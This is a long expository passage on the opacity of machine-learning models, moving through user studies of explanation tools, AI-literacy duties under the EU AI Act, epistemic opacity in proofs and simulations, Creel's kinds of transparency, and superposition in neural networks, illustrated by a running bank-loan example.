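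Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested laypeople on one type of model in one domain, so their results may not apply to loan officers. The results do show that predicting a model's output and catching its mistakes are different skills. The number of features may also matter for one task and not for another. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to pick out the more accurate model.

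### Experts misread explanations too

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists use software that draws charts to explain a model. They gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, and built six common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, which made the model's predictions jump at 38.

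Only four of the 11 participants noticed the jump or found it suspicious, and on average they identified 2.5 of the six problems. Yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the age of 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with rearranged labels that made the least important features appear the most important. These participants were less confident in the model but no less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants considered it ready for use.

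However, participants who worked with a model that adds up one curve per feature read its charts more accurately than others read the output of SHAP. SHAP is a tool that divides the credit for a complex model's prediction among its features.

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested whether even a flawed explanatory chart is better than none by asking 119 practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Those who had charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as a control group without them, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools didn't solve the problem and took more effort to use.

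Kaur and colleagues explain the result by bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. In an exploratory analysis, participants with more machine learning experience were no more accurate, while those who were less confident and more sceptical tended to be more accurate.

Most of these participants had the skill Burrell meant, but they stopped investigating once they found a plausible explanation in a chart. More technical training may therefore help such readers less than a well-placed warning like the one in the apartment experiment.

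### How many concepts people can handle

Explanations that use named concepts avoid much of the technical vocabulary, but some use a great many concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) list methods that use between 112 and 1,197 concepts to explain image models. They asked 125 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, to work with shorter lists of concepts.

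Each participant looked at ten photographs. For each one, most had to tick which concepts on a list were present, such as "bed" or "lamp", and choose which of four types of scene the model had predicted. The explanation was a weighted sum of concepts, like the final step of the bank's four-concept model. A comparison group saw ten example images for each type of scene instead.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Model's prediction identified |
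|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column gives the accuracy implied by the concepts people ticked. Longer lists took more time and led to more oversights without improving accuracy. Accuracy was slightly higher with concepts than with example images, but individual results varied so widely that a gap of three to five points means little.

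The participants also chose how many concepts an explanation should include, knowing that longer lists matched the model more often. Given five options, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32. That limit is based largely on preference, and people already missed more with 16 concepts than with 8, so designers would do better to use far fewer than 32.

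The bank's four concepts are few enough for a person to follow, but judging whether 0.8 is the right value for one's debt burden is harder than spotting a lamp in a photograph.

### Better explanations and people who can read for others

Larsson and colleagues summarise research by Tim Miller on how people explain things to each other. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. They pick out one or two causes from a long list, they care more about causes than about probabilities, and they explain things in conversation. Much explanatory software produces statistics or charts instead.

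By this standard, "you would have received the loan with a debt burden of 0.75" is a good explanation for the applicant, because it compares the refusal with the outcome she wanted. One text is unlikely to suit all three readers, because the clerk needs something else, such as a list of the documents that could correct each value, and the auditor will want error rates for different groups of customers.

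Plain language alone isn't enough either. Larsson and colleagues point to privacy policies and cookie banners, which companies write for the general public. Several studies found that most consumers don't understand them, and people overwhelmed by the amount of information tend to ignore it.

A single auditor or journalist who understands a model can explain it to thousands of applicants who have no training in statistics. The applicants then depend on that intermediary's skill, which may also fall short. For example, ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS relied on a disputed assumption about age that few defendants could have spotted.

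### The AI literacy duty in Article 4

The EU's AI Act makes education a legal duty for some organisations. Article 4 originally required them to ensure that their staff and others involved in using a system knew enough about AI. According to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*, an amendment proposed in November 2025 would have replaced this duty.

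The final amendment kept the duty but weakened it. It is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is dated 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Under the new Article 4, as quoted by 9am.works (2026), companies that supply or use AI systems "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate the systems on their behalf, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The learning platform AI Campus welcomed the change as pragmatic in *EU AI Act* (2026).

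Under this wording, the bank has to do something about the clerk's training, but it doesn't have to make sure he understands the model. It doesn't have to train the applicant, because she doesn't operate the system for the bank. Article 4 could still help her indirectly if a better-trained clerk gave her a better answer.

### Who should have to learn

Larsson and colleagues object that literacy programmes tend to treat understanding as the individual's responsibility. Users have to educate themselves, stay informed, foresee the consequences and act. At worst, the scrutiny that companies and authorities ought to face is left to their customers and citizens.

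The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that learning about machine learning may achieve little. *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy* (Stamboliev, 2023) recounts that between 2013 and 2019 the Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning algorithm to build risk profiles for benefit fraud. The system favoured Dutch nationals over foreigners and people with dual citizenship. The authorities wrongly demanded money from thousands of caregivers, many of whom fell into poverty, and the government eventually resigned. A course in machine learning would have done little to protect these families, since they had no access to the system and even the officials who used it couldn't see how it worked.

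Many scholars responded that the officials should have had an explanation of the algorithm before they used it. Stamboliev doesn't oppose this, but she argues that such an explanation would leave the affected families with few means of defending themselves. In her view, AI literacy should also cover access and power, including who takes part in developing, introducing and explaining such systems.

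Even so, rights are of little use to people who don't know they have them, and Larsson and colleagues accept that literacy can empower people. When the Court of Justice required explanations to be concise and intelligible, it made the company responsible for making them understandable to the reader. The objection is strongest against literacy programmes that replace such duties, and much weaker against those that teach people how to rely on them.

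### Familiar words with technical definitions

Explicit concept structure removes one obstacle for the applicant and the clerk by replacing code with words. "Debt burden" means something to people who can't read `W1 @ x`. But a familiar word can mislead if its technical definition differs from its ordinary meaning.

Suppose the bank renames its "steady income" concept "income stability" and computes it from the last 12 months of pay:

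income stability = 1 − (average distance of monthly income from its mean ÷ mean monthly income)

A saleswoman with a permanent contract works partly on commission, so she earns €2,000 in each of six months of the year and €4,000 in each of the other six. Her mean monthly income is €3,000 and each month's income differs from it by €1,000, so her income stability is 1 − 1,000/3,000, or about 0.67. A warehouse worker on a temporary contract that ends in four weeks earns €3,000 every month, so his income stability is 1.

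Most people would say that the saleswoman has the more stable income. If both applicants have 0.5 for payment history, 0.8 for debt burden and 0.5 for loan size, the bank's formula gives her 0.73 and him 1.4. The bank requires a score of at least 1, so it refuses her and lends to him.

Her letter gives low income stability as the reason. She sends the bank a copy of her permanent contract, but this changes nothing because the formula doesn't include contracts. She would be unlikely to guess that giving up her commission would help. If she received €2,000 every month, her income stability would rise to 1. She would then get the loan even if her debt burden rose to its maximum of 1, as long as her payment history and loan size stayed the same.

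The saleswoman read the variable's name in its everyday sense. The bank's variable measures exactly what its definition states, so this isn't a case of leakage, in which a variable carries information that doesn't belong to the named concept. The definition isn't necessarily bad either, since uneven pay may well make it harder to meet a fixed monthly instalment.

She can tell when she doesn't understand code. But with "income stability", neither she nor the clerk has any reason to look for a definition, and he may confidently give her the wrong advice. The bank could choose a more exact name, such as "evenness of monthly pay", and print the definition beside it. It could also test the name by describing the saleswoman and the warehouse worker to a few customers and asking which one the model would score higher.

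## Opacity from computations too long to check

The auditor in the bank example can read every file, but checking one refusal by hand would take her 486 days. Mathematicians faced the same difficulty in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four color theorem.

### A proof that no one can read through

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. There are infinitely many maps, so nobody can try them all. Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math* explains that mathematicians first reduced the problem to a finite set of cases, still far too many for a person to work through. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken then wrote a program to check the cases, which took more than 1,000 hours of computer time.

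Appel and Haken acknowledged that nobody can check their proof of the four color theorem without a computer, and that it dismayed many mathematicians. According to the encyclopedia entry *Four color theorem*, a later proof built on the same ideas has only 633 configurations to check, but it also needs a computer.

In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a proof in the traditional sense. Mathematicians had expected proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a person could check the whole argument. Tymoczko argued that this proof had a gap, which Appel and Haken had filled with the result of a kind of experiment on a machine. Anyone who accepts the theorem therefore relies partly on evidence that the computer worked properly.

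A surveyable proof can also be wrong. Quanta Magazine (2023) recounts that the barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-color theorem in 1879. Mathematicians could read his argument and check it, but they accepted it for over a decade before they learned that it was flawed.

*Proofs Versus Experiments* describes another complaint about the 1976 proof, that it seemed to lack structure. A reader with unlimited patience could check every case and still not see why four colours are enough. Checking a computation is therefore different from understanding it, and a long computation can prevent both.

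### Humphreys's two definitions

Humphreys generalised the problem from proofs to scientific computing in *Extending Ourselves* (2004). He called many simulations epistemically opaque because people can't directly inspect and verify most of the steps between their initial and final states.

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, distinguished a weaker and a stronger sense:

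- In the weaker sense, a process is epistemically opaque at a given time to any knower who doesn't, at that time, know all its epistemically relevant elements.
- In the stronger sense, it is essentially epistemically opaque to a knower whose nature makes such complete knowledge impossible.

The "process" is something that happens on a machine. Humphreys insists that stored code becomes a simulation only when it runs. The "knower" need not be human. Because the definition refers to a time, a process can be opaque to someone on Monday and transparent to her on Friday, after she has studied it.

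"Epistemically relevant" elements are those that matter for justifying the result. Humphreys's example is a step in a proof that one mathematician needs to see and another finds too trivial to mention. Because the definition includes the word "all", one relevant element that a person doesn't know is enough to make the process opaque to her.

The hardest word to interpret is "impossible". In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) point out that a person could check every step of a very long computation without logical contradiction. If "impossible" meant "contradictory", hardly any computation would be essentially opaque. They settle on a common-sense reading that assumes people have limited time, space and mental capacity. This fits Humphreys's own view that it makes no sense to grant humans unlimited memory and speed, even in principle.

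Humphreys thought that this kind of opacity raised a new philosophical problem, which was how people can understand and evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities. He called this the anthropocentric predicament. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had argued that simulations raise few new philosophical problems, if any. Large research teams had also produced results that no single member fully understood. Humphreys accepted the parallel but replied that the opacity of simulations has a different source, because even a group of people can't in practice reproduce the computation.

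### A billion multiplications

Suppose a computation consists of a billion multiplications, and every number in it is visible. A person who checked one multiplication per second without sleeping would need about 32 years to check them all. At ten seconds per multiplication and eight hours a day, the work would take about 950 years.

A thousand people, each checking one step per second, could check a computation of a billion steps in about 35 working days. But each would see only a thousandth of it and would have to trust the others for the rest. If each checker made one slip in every 100,000 steps, the check would contain about 10,000 slips, quite possibly more than the computer's work.

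Some long computations have a shortcut. Adding up all the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 takes 999,999 additions, but the formula n × (n + 1) ÷ 2 gives the same answer, 500,000,500,000, in three operations. Anyone who understands why the formula works doesn't need to check the additions. Humphreys makes a similar point about simulations, that the opacity between the model and its application would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that now require a long computation.

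For many simulations, nobody knows such a shortcut. Some also produce patterns that scientists can find only by running the program and can describe only with new concepts. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer following every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a mountain of tape in which turbulence or temperature would be hard to recognise.

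How much time a person has also depends on what she needs the result for. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) defines a process as opaque if the responsible decision-maker can't survey its steps in time. He applies this definition to large language models, whose steps neither users nor engineers can follow as the models produce their output. He adds that it isn't obvious they could always do so afterwards.

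### Climate models and the credit for a result

A climate model combines smaller models of the atmosphere, oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation. Jebeile and Crucifix write in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science* (2020) that one common type has several million lines of code. According to Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025), no individual scientist understands all the inner workings of such a model.

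Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010) that the parts of a complex climate model do not stay independent, so a team cannot rely on dividing them up and testing each one. One reason is the kludge, a local fix that programmers add without theoretical justification because it makes the model work.

Fixes can make it hard to assign credit for a model's accuracy. Suppose a faulty cloud module makes a region 0.6 °C too warm. The team doesn't know the cause, so it adjusts the ocean module to cool the region by 0.5 °C, leaving it only 0.1 °C too warm. Years later, someone repairs the cloud module, and the region becomes 0.5 °C too cold even though the clouds are now modeled better. Neither module can be credited with the earlier accuracy, because it came from two errors that almost cancelled out.

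When a model contains hundreds of such adjustments, any test of it tests everything in it at once. Lenhard and Winsberg call this confirmation holism. They conclude that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to work out which parts account for a model's successes and failures. Lenhard's *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2016) traces the problem to three techniques that modellers can't entirely avoid: kludging; parameterization, which replaces a process with a simplified formula; and tuning, which adjusts numbers until the output fits.

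Checking every multiplication would satisfy the auditor, but a climate scientist who had done so would still not know which assumption was responsible for the model's success.

The question matters in practice for a generation of models that gave unsuitable values for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. *Fixing High-ECS Models* asks whether scientists can repair such models piece by piece if Lenhard and Winsberg are right. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, observes that scientists do diagnose model errors. He suggests that they have a working knowledge of how their models behave, though they may not be able to spell it out. He recommends that they compile a repertoire of likely errors to guide later searches. Their success counts against the claim that diagnosis is impossible, but diagnosis could still be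 extremely difficult.

### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Creel thinks earlier accounts of opacity each identified one thing a scientist might need to know about a program, and she distinguishes three such things.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a program carries out, meaning the general rules that turn inputs into outputs. Kludges reduce this transparency. A climate model may appear to follow a tidy procedure even though hundreds of fixes have changed what it computes.

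Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Creel's main example concerns CLASS and CAMB, two standard cosmology packages. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey used both to calculate the same model and compared the results. Everyone knew what the packages were supposed to compute, but the comparison uncovered coding errors that the field had not known about. The scientists also had to check details such as the accuracy of numerical integration before the results agreed.

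Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. For example, balloons carry telescopes high into the atmosphere to measure faint radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmic rays there can flip bits in the equipment, turning a 0 into a 1, and corrupt the data. Someone who studied only the algorithm or the code would never find this kind of error. Scientists therefore use hardware that is less susceptible to these flips and can detect and repair them.

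Creel argues that each kind of transparency can exist without the others. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many different ways, so a scientist can know the algorithm without knowing how the code works. She can also trace how every unit in a small neural network responds to an image and still not know the general procedure the network uses to recognise images. A bit flipped during a run changes neither the algorithm nor the code, so knowing both wouldn't reveal the error.

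Creel argues against Humphreys's earlier idea of transparency as the ability to break a process down into steps that are acceptable both individually and in combination. She replies that one can always break a program down into steps, since a computer has to execute it in some order, but the steps may still interact in ways that nobody understands. She also thinks Humphreys puts too much weight on speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet a person can examine it afterwards. The obstacle is that examining some programs would take longer than a human lifetime.

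Tracing one path through a program is also not enough. The easiest path to follow may be the one that immediately produces an error message, which reveals little about the rest of the program. An applicant who wants to know why she was refused may need to trace only one path, but an auditor who has to approve the whole system needs to know how it treats everyone.

The CLASS and CAMB case can also support a different lesson from Creel's. The scientists discovered the errors because the two programs gave different results, which they could see without understanding how either program worked. They needed structural knowledge to locate and correct the errors. Comparing outputs may sometimes be a better way to decide whether to trust a result than reading code.

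### Degrees, machines and untidy code

Humphreys's definitions classify a process as either opaque or not, but San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. A person can learn more about a process over time, two people can know different amounts about it, and the same person can find one process harder to understand than another. He argues that even essential opacity has degrees, because knowers differ in their natural capacities. An essentially opaque process has a minimum level of opacity that a given knower can't get below.

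Treating opacity as a matter of degree fits ordinary work better than treating it as a yes-or-no property. An auditor who has checked half of a model is better off than one who has checked none of it, though the process is opaque to both by Humphreys's definition. San Pedro asks whether scientists can replace one process with a less opaque one, as they do when they use the formula for adding whole numbers instead of adding them one by one. It is less clear how to measure degrees of opacity. Counting unchecked steps would rank a thousand trivial additions as worse than one doubtful assumption on which everything depends.

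Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that Humphreys and others attribute opacity to the knower, for example to her lack of skill or her human nature. He argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from anyone's limitations and would remain even if those limitations were removed. A possible case is a bit that flipped during a run and left no record. Even a knower with perfect memory and unlimited speed could not find out what happened from the surviving files.

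Alvarado's claim is compatible with the idea that opacity is always opacity to someone. People are still the ones who lack the knowledge, and the missing record explains why. His distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because training or a faster computer would not help here, but a log kept during the run would have.

In *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, Julian Newman argues that opacity in simulations comes from developers' failure to adopt good software engineering practice, and that human limitations don't make it inevitable. Shortcuts in the code create "technical debt" that later developers have to deal with. On this view, the holism that Lenhard and Winsberg found in climate models is a symptom of bad practice. Newman expects well-designed software, made of clearly separated modules, not to be epistemically opaque.

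Durán and Formanek reply that good practice itself creates opacity. Programmers hide the details of one part of a system from people working on another, so that nobody has to think about everything at once. They also cite John Symons and Jack Horner's argument that nobody could test every possible path through a piece of software within any human timescale.

A program with 30 yes-or-no branches in a row might fit on a page, but it has 2³⁰ possible paths, or more than a billion. Testing one path per second would take 34 years. Newman has an answer if the branches are independent, because a tester can then check the two sides of each branch separately, which takes only 60 tests. But if the effect of one branch depends on the others, those tests could miss a fault that appears only with a certain combination of branches.

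So the dispute is about how far scientists can separate the parts of a model. Better engineering would surely remove some of the kludges, but it can't separate a model's clouds from its oceans where the two influence each other in the real climate.

### Trusting a process without seeing through it

People who can't check every step of a computation might still have good reasons to believe the result. Durán and Formanek base their account on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman. It holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to yield true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine, whose next cup will probably be good.

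In their version, computational reliabilism, a scientist is justified in believing the result of a simulation if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability:

- Verification and validation: verification establishes whether the program correctly solves the equations of the underlying model, and validation establishes how well the results match the real world.
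- Robustness analysis: researchers build models with different structures and see whether they all predict the same thing.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful uses.
- Expert knowledge, which is fairly weak on its own because experts can have idiosyncratic views.

These checks can fail as well. Suppose a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated starts by placing people at random. If the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, the results are worthless, however sound the rest of the simulation is. Ordinary reliabilism requires a process to be reliable but doesn't require the believer to show that it is. Durán and Formanek also require a researcher who relies on a verification method to be able to give reasons for trusting it. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

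The later proof of the four-colour theorem, which uses 633 configurations, is another reason to accept the theorem. But it builds on ideas from Appel and Haken's earlier proof, so a mistake in those ideas could affect both. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

Creel opposes an earlier proposal of this kind by Humphreys, who recommended that scientists treat some connections inside a model as a black box and improve the model by trial and error. She agrees that a system's track record matters, but scientists also want explanations, and on some leading theories, an explanation has to identify the parts of a mechanism and how they affect each other. Scientists also need to find artifacts, which are results produced by a fault in the system. They often can't verify a result without a computer, so looking inside the system is one of the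 few checks available.

Reliabilism also faces what philosophers call the generality problem. A process is reliable only as a member of some class of processes, and it isn't obvious which class to choose. A lending model might be right about 95% of all applicants but only 70% of self-employed ones. If a self-employed woman applies, both figures describe the process that assessed her, but they support very different levels of trust.

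Even if she were justified in believing the result, she would still not know why the bank refused her. Durán and Formanek set out to show when people may trust an opaque process, and their account does not make the process any less opaque.

### Simulations and neural networks in black hole imaging

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* applies this approach to a field that uses both long simulations and machine learning. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to produce images of black holes. Its data are sparse and noisy, so algorithms have to fill in the gaps. Scientists then use simulations of hot plasma in strong gravity to interpret the images, for example to estimate a black hole's mass.

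The collaboration compared its simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, with eleven observational constraints, such as the size of the source and how its brightness varies. None of the standard simulations satisfied all eleven, though two satisfied the nine that don't concern variability. Six simulations with less common assumptions passed every test at first, but each failed at least one when the scientists ran them for longer.

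The scientists couldn't tell what had gone wrong. The simulations might leave out some of the physics, someone might have measured or applied a constraint incorrectly, or a numerical problem might have made one of the predictions poor. The simulations involved no machine learning, but *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* concludes that they are opaque in much the way climate models are, since nobody can trace their successes and failures to particular assumptions.

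Astronomers used a neural network to find asteroid trails in the Hubble Space Telescope archive. First, 11,482 volunteers searched images and identified 1,488 trails, which served as training data. The network then searched the full archive and reported 2,487 new trails, of which experts confirmed 1,701. Nobody needed to know how the network made its choices, because an expert could look at each image and accept or reject the trail. The experts left almost a third of the reports unconfirmed, so the check was essential.

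A third method, PRIMO, uses machine learning without a neural network. Its developers used it to make an image of the black hole M87* about twice as sharp as the earlier one. They trained it on 30,720 snapshots from simulations of the same general kind as those that failed for Sagittarius A*. PRIMO's algorithm is comparatively transparent, but any errors in the simulations can carry over to its images. This risk is smaller for M87*, because one clear class of simulations reproduces what astronomers observe there.

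*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* proposes conditions for relying on an opaque method. The training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and researchers must track the biases their choices introduce. They should also test the method on cases where they already know the answers from other sources. If they use it beyond those cases, its results must agree with those of independent methods.

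A neural network learned to estimate the density of matter in the universe to within about 10% from a single simulated galaxy. But a network trained on one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and because it was opaque, the researchers couldn't easily find out why.

The most troubling opacity in this field therefore comes from the simulations rather than the neural networks. This doesn't mean that neural networks are easier to understand in general, because the two were used for very different tasks. The network sorted images that people can also sort, while the simulations were used to explain an object that nobody fully understands. The network was acceptable because there was an independent check on its results.

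A bank has fewer such checks. An astronomer can see a trail, but a bank's staff can't tell from an application whether the applicant will repay, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* also acknowledges that astronomy has lower stakes than criminal justice, where a person may have a right to know the reasons for a decision about her.

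### Thousands of readable rules

A system can consist entirely of named concepts and still be too large for a person to survey. Expert systems, which were popular in the 1980s, applied if-then rules that people had written. The Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to work out the components needed for its customers' computer orders. An engineer could read any single rule in XCON, but the system grew to thousands of them.

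Suppose the bank replaces its network with 5,000 rules in plain language. At ten seconds a rule, the auditor can read them all in about 14 hours. But the rules affect each other. Under one rule, an applicant's income counts as unconfirmed if she changed jobs within the past year. Under another, thousands of rules later, the bank uses the figure the applicant gave if her income is unconfirmed and the loan is below €5,000. Each rule may seem sensible, but together they let someone with a new job get a small loan based on an income nobody has checked.

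The auditor would have to compare rules in pairs to look for such effects. Checking all of the roughly 12.5 million pairs would take her almost 12 years at ten seconds each and eight hours a day, and she would still miss problems that appear only when three or more rules combine. She could use software to search for them, but then she would have to trust the software, much as mathematicians have to trust the program that checked the four-colour theorem.

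The applicant has less to check. If the bank used a decision tree 12 questions deep, the full tree could contain 4,095 questions, but her case would pass through only 12. She could read those in a couple of minutes and see exactly how they led to a refusal. Named conditions would remove this kind of opacity for her, but most of it would remain for the auditor.

Named concepts help the auditor if they shorten the explanation she has to check. In the bank's four-concept model, the final step takes four multiplications and a few additions, which she can check in about a minute. The component that produces the four values may still be too large for her to check, but she can compare a value such as "payment history: 0.4" with the applicant's payment record without following the calculation behind it. She could not do this with a value called "factor 3", even if the bank computed it in the same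 way, because she would not know what to compare it with.

None of this shows what happened during a particular run. Suppose the computer loaded an outdated file and used 0.4 for the applicant's payment history instead of 0.5. The correct value would have given her a score of 1.2 and the loan. The list of concepts and the formula are the same in either case. If the auditor repeats the final step with the recorded values, she gets 0.9 and finds nothing wrong. To discover the mistake, the auditor needs a log of which file the computer used.

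## Opacity from learned representations

Even with enough time to check every multiplication in the bank's network, neither the auditor nor the engineer would know what hidden unit 317 stands for.

Representational opacity exists because a model's learned internal variables have no known meaning in human terms. It is part of Burrell's third form of opacity, the mismatch between optimisation over many dimensions and how people give things meaning. Burrell demonstrated the mismatch with two small programs, a digit recogniser and a spam filter.

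### A digit recogniser and a spam filter

The digit recogniser is a neural network that identifies handwritten numerals. Each image is 8 by 8 pixels, so the network receives 64 numbers, which pass through a hidden layer of 25 nodes, or units. A person designing such a program would probably divide the task into parts. An 8 has two loops and a 7 has none, so a node that detected loops would be useful.

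None of the network's 25 nodes learned to detect a stroke or a loop, and a second training run gives different patterns. Even someone who could describe what one node responds to might not find the same node in the next version of the network. Training rewards a low error rate, which many different sets of weights can achieve, and it doesn't favour nodes that respond to features people have words for.

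The spam filter has a weight for each of 1,899 words. Each variable has a plain meaning, which is whether a certain word occurs in the email, and anyone can look up the weights. "Our" has a weight of 0.50, which counts towards spam. "Nigeria" is almost neutral, although many people would think of it first as a sign of spam because of the well-known fraud in which a stranger offers a share of a Nigerian fortune.

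Someone who deletes such an email might say that the sender promises money to get the reader's bank details. The filter has no variable for a promise or a request. Its score can be explained only by how much each word raised or lowered it, such as the 0.50 that "our" added. The word adds the same 0.50 to the score of a friend's email about "our holiday".

Unlike the digit recogniser, the spam filter has meaningful variables, but they still don't provide a reason that a person would give. Single words are too small a unit, since fraud depends on what the sender is trying to achieve with the whole message. A bank that built a model from explicit concepts could make the same mistake if it named hundreds of variables, each too narrow to be a reason for refusing a loan.

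### Three colours in two units

One explanation for units without a single meaning is superposition, in which a layer stores more learned features than it has units. A learned feature is a property of the input that the network has learned to represent, such as "this customer is self-employed", unlike a raw feature such as income, which the bank supplies. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by a team at the AI company Anthropic, developed the idea using networks small enough to study in full.

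*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the problem with three colours and only two dimensions to represent them. Suppose a network has to record whether an object is red, green or blue, and it has two units for the purpose, which (unlike the bank's) can output negative numbers. With three units, each colour could have its own. With two, the network can give each colour a direction, which is a fixed pair of values for the two units, and space the directions 120 degrees apart as on a colour wheel:

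- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−1/2, 0.87)
- blue: (−1/2, −0.87)

The next stage reads a colour back by multiplying each unit's value by the matching number in that colour's direction and adding the results. A red object sets the units to (1, 0). The reading for red is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the reading for green is 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × 0.87 = −1/2. The reading for blue is also −1/2, the cosine of 120 degrees.

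| What is present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for red | Reading for green | Reading for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Green | −1/2 | 0.87 | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Blue | −1/2 | −0.87 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |
| Red and green | 1/2 | 0.87 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the next stage turns negative readings into zero, a red object gives exactly 1, 0 and 0. The network can then store three colours in two units without loss, as long as only one colour occurs at a time. Red and green together each come out at half strength, and all three together cancel out, giving the same result as an object with no colour. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models can learn to superpose features that rarely occur together, which makes such collisions uncommon. At the bank, "student" and "pensioner" would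 be good candidates for superposition.

An engineer who inspects this network sees the two units, not the colours. Unit 1 is positive for red, but its value of −1/2 could mean green or blue. Unit 2 doesn't respond to red and takes opposite values for the other two. The label "red" only partly fits unit 1, and unit 2 has no good label. Researchers call units like these polysemantic. The layer still stores definite information, but as directions that combine both units.

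*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a more crowded case, with five features in two dimensions and neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. When two neighbouring features are active, the reading for either one is 1.31 instead of 1 because it includes part of the other's signal.

In a larger layer, with 1,000 units, two directions picked at random typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 1/2 for the colours, so the layer can hold far more than 1,000 features with little interference between any two. If 20 features are active at once, their combined interference with the reading of another feature is typically about 0.14. With 1,000 active features it would be about 1, which is as large as the signal. The layer can therefore hold this many features only if most of them are absent from any given input.

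### How far the evidence reaches in large models

Superposition is well established in toy networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* found features arranged in triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons, but described it as very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

The evidence from large models is less direct. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes interpretable features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, using a method meant to decode superposition. The method's success suggests that meaning lies in combinations of units, but it doesn't prove that the model uses superposition as the toy networks do, since the method was designed on that assumption.

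Other support comes from steering, in which researchers shift a model's internal values along some direction to change what it writes. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) concludes that experiments overwhelmingly support the view that language models represent concepts as approximately straight directions. It also treats overlap between features as a central difficulty. Researchers usually estimate a direction from contrasting examples, and if the polite sentences are also longer than the impolite ones, the "politeness" direction may partly represent length.

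According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a leading view is that language models compute with features, but the mechanism behind their success remains unclear. In the paper's experiments with toy networks, a narrow network represented some features and almost entirely dropped others, even though all the features were statistically alike. Wide networks represented all of them. If something similar happens in practice, a model may lack a concept for reasons unrelated to the concept's importance.

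*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* adds that some meaningful features have a more complicated shape than a single direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* calls superposition an initial theory that researchers may yet disprove, but also says that superposition makes matching particular neurons with particular features effectively impossible. It is safer to conclude that single units in large models often have no single meaning than that superposition is the whole reason.

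Unit 317 might be unreadable only because of superposition, meaning that it takes part in several features. That would be fairly good news for the engineer, because each feature could be described in ordinary words once someone found its direction. But the network may also have learned something that matches no human concept.

### What-opacity and representational opacity

Boge calls not knowing what a network has learned "what-opacity". He contrasts networks with traditional scientific models, such as the equation for an oscillation that dies down. If the equation describes a weight on a spring, one of its parameters stands for friction, and a physicist knows this before fitting the equation to data. In a network, people usually assign a meaning only to the inputs and outputs. Boge calls such models instrumental because they can predict well even though most of their parts don't stand for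 anything in particular.

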